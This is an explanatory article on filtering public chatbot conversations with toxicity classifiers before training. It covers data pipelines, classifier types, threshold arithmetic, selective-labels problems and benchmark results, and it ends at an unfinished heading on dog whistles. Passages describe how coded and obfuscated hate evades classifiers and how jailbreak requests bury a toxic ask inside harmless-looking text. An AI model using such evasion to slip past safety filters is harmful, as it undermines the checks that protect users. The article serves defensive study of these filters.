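# Toxicity classifiers as filters on user conversations used for training

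## How conversations with users reach a training set

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text for how likely it is to be hateful, abusive or otherwise harmful. Developers who train a chatbot on its conversations with the public can first run those conversations through a classifier and remove any text that scores above a chosen cut-off. Any such training filter will miss some hateful messages and remove some harmless ones.

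Deployment data are the conversations and feedback that a developer collects from a released chatbot's users and considers for training. The most direct way to use them is dialog-based learning, in which the developer periodically retrains the chatbot on its recent conversations. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the appeal of this method largely to cost, since the alternative is to keep paying people to hold conversations and then curate the results. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a report on a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public, adds that real users talk about their own interests, while paid workers talk about what their instructions suggest. Some users are also abusive, as Microsoft found with Tay, a chatbot it soon had to pull from Twitter.

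Shuster and colleagues planned to retrain BlenderBot 3 in large successive batches rather than update it during a chat, so conversations can be screened before the next batch.

### From the chat window to the training batch

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her write a letter to her landlord. She dislikes the first draft and swears at the chatbot, and its second draft is good.

The user's settings first determine whether that conversation can be used for training. OpenAI may train its models on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and it does not train on temporary chats, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic uses chats to improve its Claude models if the user has allowed it, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* Even if the woman has opted out of training at OpenAI, the company may still train on the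 entire conversation, including the swearing, if she presses thumbs-down on the first draft. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule, under which the company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

Next the developer removes personal details, here the landlord's name and the address of the flat. Anthropic detaches chats from the user's account identity and filters or obfuscates sensitive data. OpenAI promises in *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* to remove personal identifiers "wherever possible", which concedes that some will remain. Software can do part of this work. OpenAI (2025) says a model called Privacy Filter can distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details. Once the account name is removed, the later screening filter can judge only the text and cannot consider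 a habitual troll's record, unless the developer keeps a pseudonym that links one person's messages.

The classifier then gives each message a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the filter treats the message as toxic if its score exceeds a set threshold. If no message exceeds the threshold, the conversation enters the training set. Otherwise, the developer can delete the message, delete the whole conversation, or pass it to a human reviewer, who may let it back in. The large companies describe this step less readily than the earlier ones. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* mentions filters against hate speech, but for public web text. A flagged conversation may still be used to train some models. Anthropic lists a safety flag as a separate ground for using a chat to improve its detection of misuse and to train models for its Safeguards team.

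### What the model learns from, and what the filter reads

The last step is training itself, and here it matters a good deal which part of the conversation the model is learning to produce. Weeks and colleagues describe the data as pairs: a context *c*, made up of the last few turns, and a response *r*, the message that follows. Training adjusts the model *M* to maximise

log *M*(*r*₁ | *c*) + log *M*(*r*₂ | *c*, *r*₁) + log *M*(*r*₃ | *c*, *r*₁, *r*₂) + …

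which is the log-probability of each successive piece of the response, given the context and the pieces before it. An insult in *r* is therefore something the model learns to produce. An insult in *c* is something it learns to reply to.

In dialog-based learning as Weeks and colleagues define it, *r* is always the user's message, so that the bot does not reinforce its own failures. This works when both sides talk similarly. Shuster and colleagues point out that it doesn't work for assistants, because people give an assistant orders and do not want orders back. The developer of an assistant has to learn instead from users' written comments, signs of pleasure or annoyance in their next message, or ratings of the model's replies.

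In the landlord letter example, a model trained on the user's words would learn the swearing, so the filter should catch it. A model trained on its own well-received replies would learn to write a patient second draft under abuse, and a filter that reads the user's turn would discard that good example. A filter that reads only the reply can miss hateful content, because "Yes, I agree completely" is harmless by itself but hateful after a hateful question. It can also flag acceptable replies. OpenAI warns in its guide to its moderation service that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content it is refusing to help with.

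A thumbs-up on a hateful reply contains no text for a filter to check, but it still pushes the model towards more such replies. Shuster and colleagues paid workers to re-judge messages that BlenderBot 3's users had rated, and the workers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. The team did not yet know how much of the disagreement came from people acting in bad faith.

For BlenderBot 3, users' messages were much riskier training material than the bot's. Workers judged 31% of the human messages to be bad and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all human messages. They found no rude messages among those they disliked from the smaller version of the bot.

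Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TOXICCHAT*, tested how much a classifier improves when it is given more of the exchange. They labelled about 10,000 opening messages that people had sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, and trained the same small model three times. The model caught 68.7% of the toxic messages when given the user's message, 58.7% when given only Vicuna's reply, and 69.2% when given both, a negligible gain over the message alone. The labels described the user's message, so these figures show that a reply is a weak clue to a toxic request, but they don't measure how well such a model would find toxic replies.

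### Three kinds of classifier

A supervised toxicity classifier is trained on many thousands of comments that annotators have marked as toxic or harmless. It learns to predict those marks and can then score text that nobody has marked. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The public data sets used for this work come largely from comment sections. For example, Jigsaw based one competition for researchers on about two million comments from a platform called Civil Comments.

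*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API and found 29 that used it to filter training text. The paper also explains why the service's scores are easy to misread. A score of 0.8 does not mean that eight in ten readers would object, or that the message is severe. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real chat log. The service scores each text without considering the sender or earlier turns. It also scores only the first 501 characters, so most of a chat message that opens with a page of pasted text goes unscored. Jigsaw also retrained the model without fixed version numbers. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number above the toxicity threshold fell by 49%.

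Perspective is still running in late 2026, but its last day is 31 December, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February and will not directly help users migrate, so anyone who builds a filter now needs something else. Supervised classifiers can be built without Jigsaw. The BlenderBot 3 team trained their own on labelled Wikipedia comments and on dialogues in which people tried to provoke a bot, and theirs does take the preceding dialogue as input.

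A moderation endpoint is a classifier that an AI developer hosts and lets others query over the internet. OpenAI's is free and current, and it also runs on a supervised model. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026) lists de-identified real-world data, expert labels and synthetic examples among the model's training material. The endpoint differs from Perspective mainly in what it returns, which is a yes-or-no flag for each text plus a score from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories. Hate covers attacks on people for traits such as race, religion, disability or caste, and harassment covers attacks on anyone else, such as chess players in OpenAI's example. The endpoint can score a user's input and the model's output separately. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and tells developers who rely on the scores that they may need to recalibrate, so thresholds can become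 outdated, as they can with Perspective.

The third kind, a guard model, is a language model that a developer has trained or prompted to label conversations against a written content policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* presents one whose weights anyone can download. The developer writes a policy that defines what counts as a violation. Mozilla.ai's documentation, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, describes software that gives the model this policy as the system message, the standing instruction a chat model receives before anything else. The model then reasons about the text and ends its answer with the word VIOLATION or SAFE. Because this set-up produces a label rather than a score, a developer who wants a stricter filter has to rewrite the policy instead of lowering a threshold, as they would with a scoring classifier.

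A written policy is quick to revise. If a new euphemism for an ethnic group starts to circulate, the developer can add a sentence about it to the policy that afternoon, while a supervised classifier needs fresh labels and another round of training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* lists offline labelling among the model's intended uses, and screening a stored batch of chats is a task of that kind. OpenAI was still supporting the model in March 2026, when it published ready-made policies for it in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*. This flexibility may come with some loss of accuracy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that classifiers trained on large labelled sets still do better on complex tasks.

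### Thresholds and errors

Two rates describe how well a filter works at a given threshold. Recall is the share of toxic messages that it catches, and one minus recall is the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall or the false-positive rate, because the filter still flags every message it flagged before. Residual toxicity is the share of the remaining messages that are toxic after filtering.

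Lin and colleagues' work with Perspective shows how much the choice of threshold can change these numbers. At 0.7, the value Jigsaw recommended, Perspective caught 2.7% of the toxic messages in their test set. They had also used it to reduce the number of messages people had to read, accepting as harmless anything that scored below roughly 0.04. In a trial sample, this lower threshold missed only one of the 48 toxic messages. But it cleared only about three-fifths of all messages, and people had to read the rest, most of which were harmless.

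Classifiers miss several kinds of hateful message, and two are especially relevant here. Coded hate uses words that look harmless to outsiders. A complaint that "globalists" run the banks may pass as a remark about trade policy, although the writer and the intended readers take the word to mean Jews. Obfuscated hate is openly hateful wording whose written form has been altered to evade software, as in "immigrants are st0opid". People easily recognise the altered word, but coded hate is harder for them too, since the annotators who supply a classifier's labels may not know the code.

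Hartmann and colleagues cite an example of the opposite error from Jigsaw's own early tests, in which Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, although it names an identity and attacks nobody.

### How this differs from live moderation

The same classifier can also screen a chat as it happens, which is where most people who have encountered one did so. BlenderBot 3 ran a safety classifier and a keyword list on each user message and each draft reply, and if either flagged the text, the bot abruptly changed the subject. Users could see that something had happened, and they could rephrase their message or press thumbs-down and explain.

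A training filter works on stored text after the user has gone. Users don't see its decisions and so can't appeal them, and the developer loses the complaints that would otherwise reveal a faulty filter. If it discards messages in one dialect more often than in others, the only sign is that those messages are missing from the training set, which someone has to check for. The advantage of filtering offline is that nobody is waiting for an answer, so the developer can use a slower guard model or have a person read the doubtful cases.

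A toxic message that a classifier misses can also do more harm in training data than in a live chat. In a private chat, a hateful message that gets past moderation reaches only the bot, and a hateful reply reaches one person. Weeks and colleagues studied how training on such messages can make the updated model, which serves everybody, give toxic answers even to people who have typed nothing offensive. A threshold tuned for live use, where too many false alarms drive customers away, may therefore be too lenient for choosing training data.

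## What a filter's error rates imply for the data it passes

A filter's recall is measured only on toxic text, and its false-positive rate only on harmless text. The makeup of the data that passes the filter also depends on the base rate, the share of incoming conversations that are toxic.

Call the base rate *p*, recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*. The filter misses a fraction 1 − *r* of the toxic conversations, so the toxic ones that stay make up *p*(1 − *r*) of the original batch. It keeps a fraction 1 − *f* of the harmless ones, which make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) of the original batch. Dividing the toxic part by everything kept gives the residual toxicity:

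residual toxicity = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose a developer collects 1,000,000 conversations, 2% of them toxic, and screens them with a filter that has 80% recall and a 3% false-positive rate. These numbers and all later variations on them are invented.

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 16,000 | 29,400 | 45,400 |
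| Kept | 4,000 | 950,600 | 954,600 |

The filter reduces the toxic share of conversations from 2% to 0.42%. Only 35% of the conversations it flags are toxic, so the developer discards almost two harmless conversations for every toxic one.

The toxic share of the filtered data depends almost entirely on recall. Eliminating every false positive without losing any recall would only lower that share from 0.42% to 0.41%. False positives matter because they remove non-toxic conversations from the data. Recall in practice can also be far below the 80% assumed here. Lin and colleagues measured 2.7% for Perspective at its recommended threshold, which would leave 19,460 of the 20,000 toxic conversations in the data.

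The rates in the example apply to whole conversations, so a developer can't directly substitute rates measured on single messages. If one flagged message is enough to delete a conversation, each message in a harmless conversation is another chance for the filter to delete it by mistake. With a false-positive rate of 3% per message and independent errors, the filter would wrongly remove 14% of harmless five-message conversations (1 − 0.97⁵). The actual loss would be somewhat smaller because errors tend to cluster in the same conversations. A chat about a crime novel, for example, may trigger the filter several times.

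### Base rates

The same filter can look excellent in a test and poor in use. Here is the example's filter, with the same recall and false-positive rate, at four base rates:

| Toxic share before filtering | Share of flags that are correct | Residual toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 17% |
| 10% | 75% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 35% | 0.42% |
| 0.5% | 12% | 0.10% |

Researchers often test classifiers on sets that are half toxic, where nearly all of this filter's flags would be correct. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, corrects for this by also calculating precision, the share of flags that are correct, at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

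In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured how wrong a precision estimate can be when it is carried over from one dataset to another, though they used financial data rather than speech. They took a program that infers economic announcements from sudden price moves and checked its detections against the official calendar. On a set of dates that all had announcements, every detection was correct. On a set where only about a tenth of the dates had one, precision was 18.3%. Someone who had tested the program only on dates rich in announcements would have expected 95.5%. The textbook formula for precision, *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*], where *p* is prevalence, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, predicted 17.7%. Huang and colleagues argue that recall and the false-positive rate carry over from one collection to another while precision does not. Recall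 may be less stable than they argue, since it was 90% on the first set of dates and about two-thirds on the other.

A developer needs a base rate to use the formula on real chats, but the published figures come from classifiers that also make errors. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five commercial chatbots had shared publicly. OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 2.9% of the user turns, and Detoxify, an open-source supervised classifier, flagged 4.1%. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their logs. The rates there were about twice as high, with the endpoint flagging 6.05% of user turns and Detoxify 8.12%.

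Much of this is not hate. Sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the user turns that the endpoint flagged in WildChat. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an earlier version of the endpoint on a million conversations with 25 language models. It flagged 54,427 of them, but only 3,591 (0.36% of the total) for hate. If that were the true share of hate in a batch, only about 9% of the example filter's flags would be correct. Zheng and colleagues expected the true amount of harmful content to be higher than the amount flagged, because the endpoint's recall might be low.

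A flagged share can be well above or below the base rate. In the example, the filter flags 4.54% of the conversations although only 2% are toxic. The flagged share *q* equals *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*, which rearranges to:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

If the endpoint had the example filter's error rates, WildChat's flag rate of 6.05% would imply a base rate of 4.0%. With a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it would imply 10.3%. A developer who hasn't measured the classifier's errors on similar conversations can't choose between these estimates.

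In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, labelled 1.25 million comments from the Civil Comments collection and flagged 22.3% of them as toxic. It caught 65.1% of the comments that human raters had marked as toxic and wrongly flagged 18.8% of the others. These rates imply that about 7.6% of the comments were toxic. A training filter built on Haiku's labels would have reduced that share to 3.4% of the comments it passed, but it would also have removed nearly a fifth of the harmless comments.

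### What kind of toxicity stays

Now suppose that half of the 20,000 toxic conversations contain open hate, which the filter catches 95% of the time, and half contain coded hate, which it catches 65% of the time. Overall recall is still 80%, and 4,000 toxic conversations pass the filter, but 3,500 of them contain coded hate and only 500 contain open hate. Filtering has raised coded hate's share of the toxic conversations from 50% to 87.5%.

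Filtering therefore changes the kind of toxicity in the data as well as the amount. There is much less coded hate than before, but the remaining toxicity is harder to notice. A developer who spot-checks the kept data by searching for slurs will find very few and may overestimate how well the filter worked.

A single recall figure can also mislead because it depends on the mix of toxic messages. The filter's 80% is an average over those in this batch. If coded hate made up 80% of the toxic conversations instead of half, overall recall would drop to 71% with the same classifier. So a developer can apply a benchmark's recall figure to the chats only if both contain a similar mix of hate.

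### Which harmless conversations go

The filter's errors on harmless text can be just as uneven. Audits have measured gaps between dialects in real classifiers. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of the harmless conversations, or 49,000, are in a particular dialect, and that the filter wrongly flags 9% of these and 3% of the rest. It removes 4,410 of the dialect's conversations and keeps 44,590. The dialect's share of the harmless data falls from 5.0% before filtering to 4.7% after.

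A filter can wrongly remove harmless conversations in one dialect at three times the usual rate and still barely change that dialect's share of the data. The share depends on how much of the dialect's speech survives, and 91% survival is close to the usual 97%. Comparing false-positive rates across dialects will therefore reveal a biased filter that a check of each dialect's share would usually miss.

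Even the 9% can hide a much larger loss, because it is an average over all conversations in the dialect. If 4,900 of the 49,000 conversations contain friendly banter with words that outsiders would take as insults, and the filter flags 63% of those and 3% of the rest, the average is exactly 9%. The developer would keep 97% of the dialect's other conversations, such as recipes and job applications, but lose almost two-thirds of its banter. A model trained on the result would have comparatively few examples of how the dialect's speakers tease each other.

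### Moving the threshold

The developer can keep fewer toxic conversations by lowering the threshold, but has to give up more harmless ones. Here are three possible thresholds for the same classifier and the original batch:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Toxic kept | Harmless removed | Residual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 8,000 | 4,900 | 0.81% |
| Middle | 80% | 3% | 4,000 | 29,400 | 0.42% |
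| Low | 90% | 8% | 2,000 | 78,400 | 0.22% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle removes another 4,000 toxic conversations and 24,500 harmless ones, or about six harmless conversations for each toxic one. Lowering it from middle to low removes only 2,000 more toxic conversations and another 49,000 harmless ones, or about 25 for each toxic one. The ratio rises because lower-scoring text is more often harmless. The middle threshold is the best of the three for a developer who considers training on one toxic conversation as bad as losing ten harmless ones.

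The number of harmless conversations removed for each toxic one also depends on the base rate. If only 0.5% of the batch were toxic, the last step would remove about 100. A threshold that suits a chatbot with many abusive users may therefore discard too many harmless conversations from one that helps people with their tax returns.

A developer can reduce the trade-off by using two thresholds. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, accepts text that scores below 0.1 on Detoxify and rejects text that scores above 0.5. It can send anything in between to a language model to check. For clinical, legal or social-science text, it recommends raising the lower threshold to 0.2, so that fewer sober discussions of sensitive topics go to the language model. Because the language model checks only text about which the classifier is unsure, toxic text that the classifier confidently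 scores as safe, such as coded hate that scores 0.05, still enters the training set.

Lowering the threshold can't recover all such misses. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) examined 36 harmful image posts that automated moderation on the social network Bluesky had missed. In 22 of them, a relevant score lay between 0.55 and the threshold, so a lower threshold could have caught them. In the other 14, none of the scores used by Bluesky's rules was close to the threshold, although the classifier had given high scores in categories that the rules didn't use.

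### Learning only from flags

Developers can have people review flagged conversations and use the verdicts to test the filter or train a better one. But nobody reviews the conversations the filter let through. This is a selective-labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases ever get a correct label. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial. The known outcomes therefore come only from released defendants, who are not a random sample of all defendants.

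In the example, reviewers would read 45,400 flagged conversations and confirm that 16,000 were toxic. They would get the same result if the batch contained 40,000 toxic conversations and the filter caught only 40% of them. But 24,000 toxic conversations would then stay in the data, and residual toxicity would be 2.5%, six times the rate in the example. An audit of the flags measures only precision, so it can't distinguish these two situations.

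A filter with a fixed threshold gives unflagged text no chance of review. Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that were less likely to enter it, but here there are no reviewed examples of unflagged text to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* warns that standard corrections often fail when an earlier decision determines which cases get labels.

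Retraining on the reviewed flags has the same weakness. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) analyses a learner that finds out the right answer only when it says yes, like someone who must bite an apple to learn whether it is rotten. Suppose that exactly one phrase is hateful and the learner doesn't know which. If it receives the right answer after every message, it needs to make only one mistake. If it receives the answer only after flagging a message, the number of mistakes can grow with the square root of the number of messages, even with the best strategy. The learner has to flag some innocent-looking phrases to find out about them, and it misses the hateful one every time until it first flags it.

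The remedy for one-sided feedback is to have people read a random sample of the conversations the filter keeps. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses similar random checks for a different kind of classifier with the same problem.

Singh and colleagues ran both kinds of audit on Bluesky's moderation service and got very different results. They reviewed 1,000 posts that the service had labelled as harmful and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They then read 1,000 random posts and judged 27 to be harmful, of which the service had labelled six. That is a recall of 22.2%, although with so few harmful posts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 41%. The service labelled six of the ten harmful posts in categories that software labels, mainly sexual and graphic content, and none of the 17 in categories that moderators label by hand, which include intolerance,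 rudeness and threats.

Random checks require large samples when toxicity is rare. A reviewer who reads 1,000 kept conversations from the example should find about four toxic ones, which is compatible with a residual toxicity rate from 0.1% to 1.0%. Reviewers would have to read roughly 92,000 conversations to estimate the rate to within about 10% of its true value.

Looking for unflagged text that resembles flagged text requires less reviewing. Singh and colleagues examined 336 unlabelled image posts that closely resembled labelled ones and found the 36 missed posts described above, or 10.7%, whereas about 2% of the unlabelled posts in their random sample were harmful. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses both methods to build a moderation benchmark, with 1,000 random Bluesky posts and 1,000 unlabelled posts that resemble labelled ones. Searching by resemblance can't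 replace the random sample, however, because a new euphemism may resemble nothing the filter has caught.

Using a second classifier also helps. In WildChat, at least one of Detoxify and the endpoint flagged 10.46% of user turns, but both flagged only 3.73%. Zhao and colleagues manually checked examples that only one had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each classifier was missing a good deal that the other caught. Text that both miss, which may include much of the coded hate, still goes undetected.

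Some evidence suggests that a model trained only on a filter's flags can still recognise toxic messages that the filter missed. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, on the messages that OpenAI's endpoint had flagged most strongly, together with some normal ones. They then tested it on a small set built around toxic messages that the endpoint had not flagged. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.65, compared with 0.35 before this training and 0.36 for the endpoint's next version. But GPT-4 had written an explanation for each training message, so the model learned from more than the flags. The researchers had also picked the test messages by hand, so the test could include only hate that they recognised.

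Selective labels cause more trouble as language changes. If users adopt new euphemisms and the example filter's recall for coded hate falls from 65% to 45%, the filter passes another 2,000 toxic conversations, and residual toxicity rises from 0.42% to 0.63%. But the number of flags falls by only about 4%, and their precision falls from 35% to 32%. A developer who watches only the flags might conclude that users have become slightly less toxic. If the developer then retrains the filter on those flags, its examples of hate will not include the new euphemisms.

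The base rate can also change over time. In WildChat, the share of toxic replies from the chatbot fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update of OpenAI's models. A developer who sees a change in the number of flags therefore needs fresh labels from a random sample to tell whether users, the chatbot or the filter's accuracy has changed.

### From residue to behaviour

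All these calculations assume that people agree on which conversations are toxic. Singh and colleagues agreed with only 51% of the "rude" labels they reviewed on Bluesky. Most of the labeled posts were replies, and the reviewers could not see what each one was replying to. A stricter or looser definition of toxicity would change the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate, and therefore the residue.

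A more serious limit is that residual toxicity describes the data, while the developer ultimately cares about how the chatbot behaves. The formula gives the same 0.42% whether the 4,000 remaining toxic conversations repeat one slogan or contain 4,000 different insults. It also does not account for whether the model learns to produce the toxic text or only to reply to it, or whether the text comes from thousands of users or from a few whom the developer could remove.

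A developer cannot assume that halving the number of toxic samples a filter misses will halve the harm. *Optimus* (2025), which proposes a defence for chatbots trained on conversations that may be toxic, found that the samples its filter missed could still make a chatbot toxic. Work on other kinds of harmful data suggests that harm does not closely track the amount a filter misses. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators still produced some unsafe images after a filter had removed every image it judged unsafe from their training data. A majority vote found only 1.0% of the images that passed the filter unsafe, too few to explain the result, and the paper suggests that the models were combining elements of individually safe images.

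*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out text related to biological threats could keep a language model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, but it cites other experiments in which training on harmful text sometimes made models safer. It speculates that toxicity is different because a model can be rude without precise knowledge. If so, a chatbot might produce insults even if the filter removed every toxic example, or it might learn to avoid insults from a few examples the filter missed. Only training experiments can show how a chatbot responds to the toxic text that a particular filter misses.

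## Benchmark tests: the hateful messages that classifiers miss

The calculations above assumed a filter that catches 80% of toxic messages. In tests on labelled messages, recall ranges from under 3% to over 99%. It depends heavily on whether the classifier was trained on text similar to what it screens.

Most older classifiers were trained on text from comment sections and social media, where people address each other and state their views. Chatbot users mostly ask questions or give instructions. Someone who despises a religious minority might insult its members on a forum but ask a chatbot to write a comic monologue about them. That request can be entirely polite, so a classifier that has learned to associate toxicity with insults will detect little in it.

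### ToxicChat

Lin and colleagues built ToxicChat, their set of opening messages to Vicuna, to measure this mismatch. They drew a random sample from two weeks of traffic on the chatbot's public demo in spring 2023. Four researchers first labelled the same 720 messages as toxic or harmless, with 96% agreement. Two people then read each message, and the group discussed any disagreements. They also used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages they had missed. Of the 10,166 messages in the finished set, 7.1% were toxic. The label doesn't separate hate from other kinds of toxicity.

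The team tested four existing classifiers on half of ToxicChat. They also trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on several older collections of toxic text and then on the other half of ToxicChat. The last column covers what they called jailbreaking queries, in which the user hides a toxic request inside harmless-looking text to trick the chatbot.

| Classifier | Recall | Share of flags that are correct | Disguised requests caught |
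|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 2.7% | 90.9% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI's endpoint (2023) | 11.7% | 84.3% | 10.5% |
| ToxDectRoBERTa | 22.4% | 75.9% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 6.3% | 60.5% |
| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw's comments | 19.0% | 57.1% | 4.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on ConvAbuse | 46.7% | 59.5% | 32.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxiGen | 61.3% | 20.4% | 80.0% |
| RoBERTa trained on six older sets combined | 37.2% | 50.2% | 5.1% |
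| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 68.7% | 75.9% | 83.5% |

HateBERT, trained on Reddit posts, caught most of the toxic messages, but about 15 of every 16 messages it flagged were harmless. Combining the six older collections didn't solve the problem either. ConvAbuse was the best of the six overall. It consists of abuse aimed at conversational software, so it is the closest to chatbot text. Training on a few thousand messages from the chatbot itself worked better than any of them, but the resulting model still missed 31% of the toxic messages.

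Disguised requests were hard to catch because most of their words are harmless. A user may describe a game or a fictional character at length and mention the toxic part only briefly. All but one of the models trained on older collections caught a smaller share of disguised requests than of toxic messages in general. The exception was trained on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements that includes a lot of implied hate, but four-fifths of that model's flags were wrong. The test half contained only about 90 disguised requests, so the percentages in the last column are rough.

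The design slightly favours Perspective. Lin and colleagues evaluated the classifiers only on messages that people had read, so toxic messages that were skipped because Perspective scored them low didn't count as its misses.

Perspective does much better on some other text. *HateBench* (2025) tested hate-speech detectors on chatbot-written text and reports an F1 score of 0.82 for Perspective, compared with 0.05 on ToxicChat. The two tests define violations differently and contain different proportions of them, so the type of text explains only part of the gap. But a developer who had seen only the HateBench score would have had no reason to expect such a low score on ToxicChat.

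### Current guard models

OpenAI has since replaced the model behind its endpoint, and many developers now use guard models. *Opir* (2026), a paper on safety classifiers, credits Llama Guard with pioneering the approach in 2023. Llama Guard's developers fine-tuned Llama 2, a general language model, on examples in six categories of unsafe content. Later guard models include WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

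These models do better on ToxicChat than the 2023 classifiers did, but by very different amounts. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lists F1 scores of 0.51 for Llama Guard 4, 0.71 for WildGuard and 0.83 for the best version of Qwen3Guard. Papers on guard models often give only F1, which does not reveal the false-negative rate. It does limit it, though. Since precision can't exceed 1,

recall ≥ F1 / (2 − F1)

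Qwen3Guard's F1 score of 0.83 means that it missed at most 29% of the toxic messages. Llama Guard 4 may have missed as many as 65%.

Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" label for doubtful cases. Its score of 0.83 comes from the loose setting, which lets those cases pass. Under the strict setting, which flags them, the 8-billion-parameter version's F1 score falls to 0.69. Flagging more messages can't lower recall, so the drop must come from additional false alarms.

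The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) tested 15 guard models in a single run and reported an F1 score of 0.26 for Llama Guard 4 on ToxicChat, about half the figure in *OpenGuardrails*. It reported 0.30 for Llama Guard 3, compared with 0.54 in *OpenGuardrails*. Differences in the prompt, the policy or the selection of messages could explain these gaps. A developer would therefore have to measure a guard model's recall in the configuration they plan to use.

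In *RealGuard* (2026), which pools results from several public benchmarks of harmful content, Llama Guard 4 missed 36% of harmful requests and WildGuard missed 10%. They missed more of the harmful replies from chatbots, 47% and 28% respectively. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a similar difficulty on one benchmark, where adversarial prompts are easy to flag but harmful replies are hard to catch. The miss rates for replies can be more relevant, since the developer of an assistant may train it on its own replies.

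*HaloGuard 2.0* also reports that its developers' small input guard has a false-negative rate of 9.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.3%, and that 91.8% of its flags are correct. If all three figures describe one pooled test set, about 35% of the messages in that set were harmful. At ToxicChat's base rate of 7.1%, only about 62% of the flags would be correct with the same error rates.

All these benchmarks count many kinds of harm together. To find out which hateful messages get through, researchers have to test each kind separately.

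### Implied hate

Implied hate contains no slur, profanity or explicit insult. If someone writes that the town was safe until a family of a certain religion moved in, readers draw the hateful conclusion themselves. A classifier that has learned which words tend to appear in messages labeled toxic has no such word to detect.

HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, is a suite of short statements for testing this and other abilities. Each group of statements tests one thing, such as whether a classifier recognises a threat or can distinguish an insult from a complaint that quotes it. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five open systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. The English suite has about 140 statements of implied hate, of which the systems missed the following shares:

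- a keyword list, 61%
- a supervised toxicity classifier, 42%
- the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, 15%
- Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters, 8.6%
- PolyGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model for 17 languages, 0.7%

PolyGuard missed only one English statement, but it also flagged 61% of the harmless statements that resembled hate. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of them. A low miss rate can therefore result partly from flagging anything on a sensitive subject.

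Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a system gives a randomly chosen statement of implied hate a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless look-alike. Random guessing would give 0.5. The supervised classifier achieved 0.52 in English, so no threshold would have made it much use on these statements. The larger Qwen3Guard achieved 0.84 and PolyGuard 0.87. Individual native speakers reached 0.99 on a comparable measure, although the English suite included only statements on which most annotators agreed.

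The keyword list caught some implied hate that contained no insults, largely because the list included words for groups of people. These same words caused many of its false alarms.

There are several reasons for caution about these results. The three authors all hold positions at a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, and their paper argues for that approach. However, they tested none of the company's products, and they released their code and the output for every statement. The implied-hate statements in each language come from only about 20 sentence templates, so a system that fails on one template may fail on several statements. Developers designed the guard models to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy rather than to moderate hate speech. HateCheck's statements have been public since 2021 and may be in the models' training data, which would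 make the measured miss rates too low.

### Dog whistles and euphemisms

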